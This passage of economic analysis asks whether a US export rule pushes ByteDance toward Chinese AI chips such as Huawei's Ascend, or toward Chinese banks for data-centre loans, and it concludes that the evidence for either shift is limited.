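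Companies that turn to Chinese chips may not choose Huawei. In June, ByteDance was in talks to buy chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai designer, and was considering a similar deal with Baidu. Huawei could not meet all the demand anyway. At the reported price of $16,000, ByteDance's loan would buy 1.85 million Ascend 950DTs, nearly six times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. While that shortage lasts, extra demand may raise Huawei's prices more than the number of chips it sells.

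Chinese chips are also a poor replacement for training models, which is the work the rule affects most. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* argues that they are more competitive for running finished models than for training new ones, and ByteDance went abroad largely to train. ByteDance might apply for licences or train smaller models rather than move everything to Ascend.

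The evidence for a move to Chinese banks is weaker. Huawei's history shows that it can happen, since its foreign lenders stopped lending to it within a year in 2018 and 2019. American banks now have a reason to avoid some data centres with Chinese customers, and Chinese and Southeast Asian banks are already relatively exposed to such projects, according to a report by the French bank Natixis cited by Reuters. But there is no report of a Chinese bank taking over any of the delayed loans. A Chinese lender could provide the money, but the data centres would still need the missing licence to get their chips, and without chips they would have little use for a loan.

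ByteDance has not had to switch from global banks to Chinese ones. It borrowed from global banks more cheaply in 2026 than in 2024, and no available report suggests that those banks have tried to change the terms since November. Huawei's loan isn't evidence of the rule's effect either, because Huawei turned to Chinese banks seven years earlier and borrowed from them again four weeks before the rule took effect.
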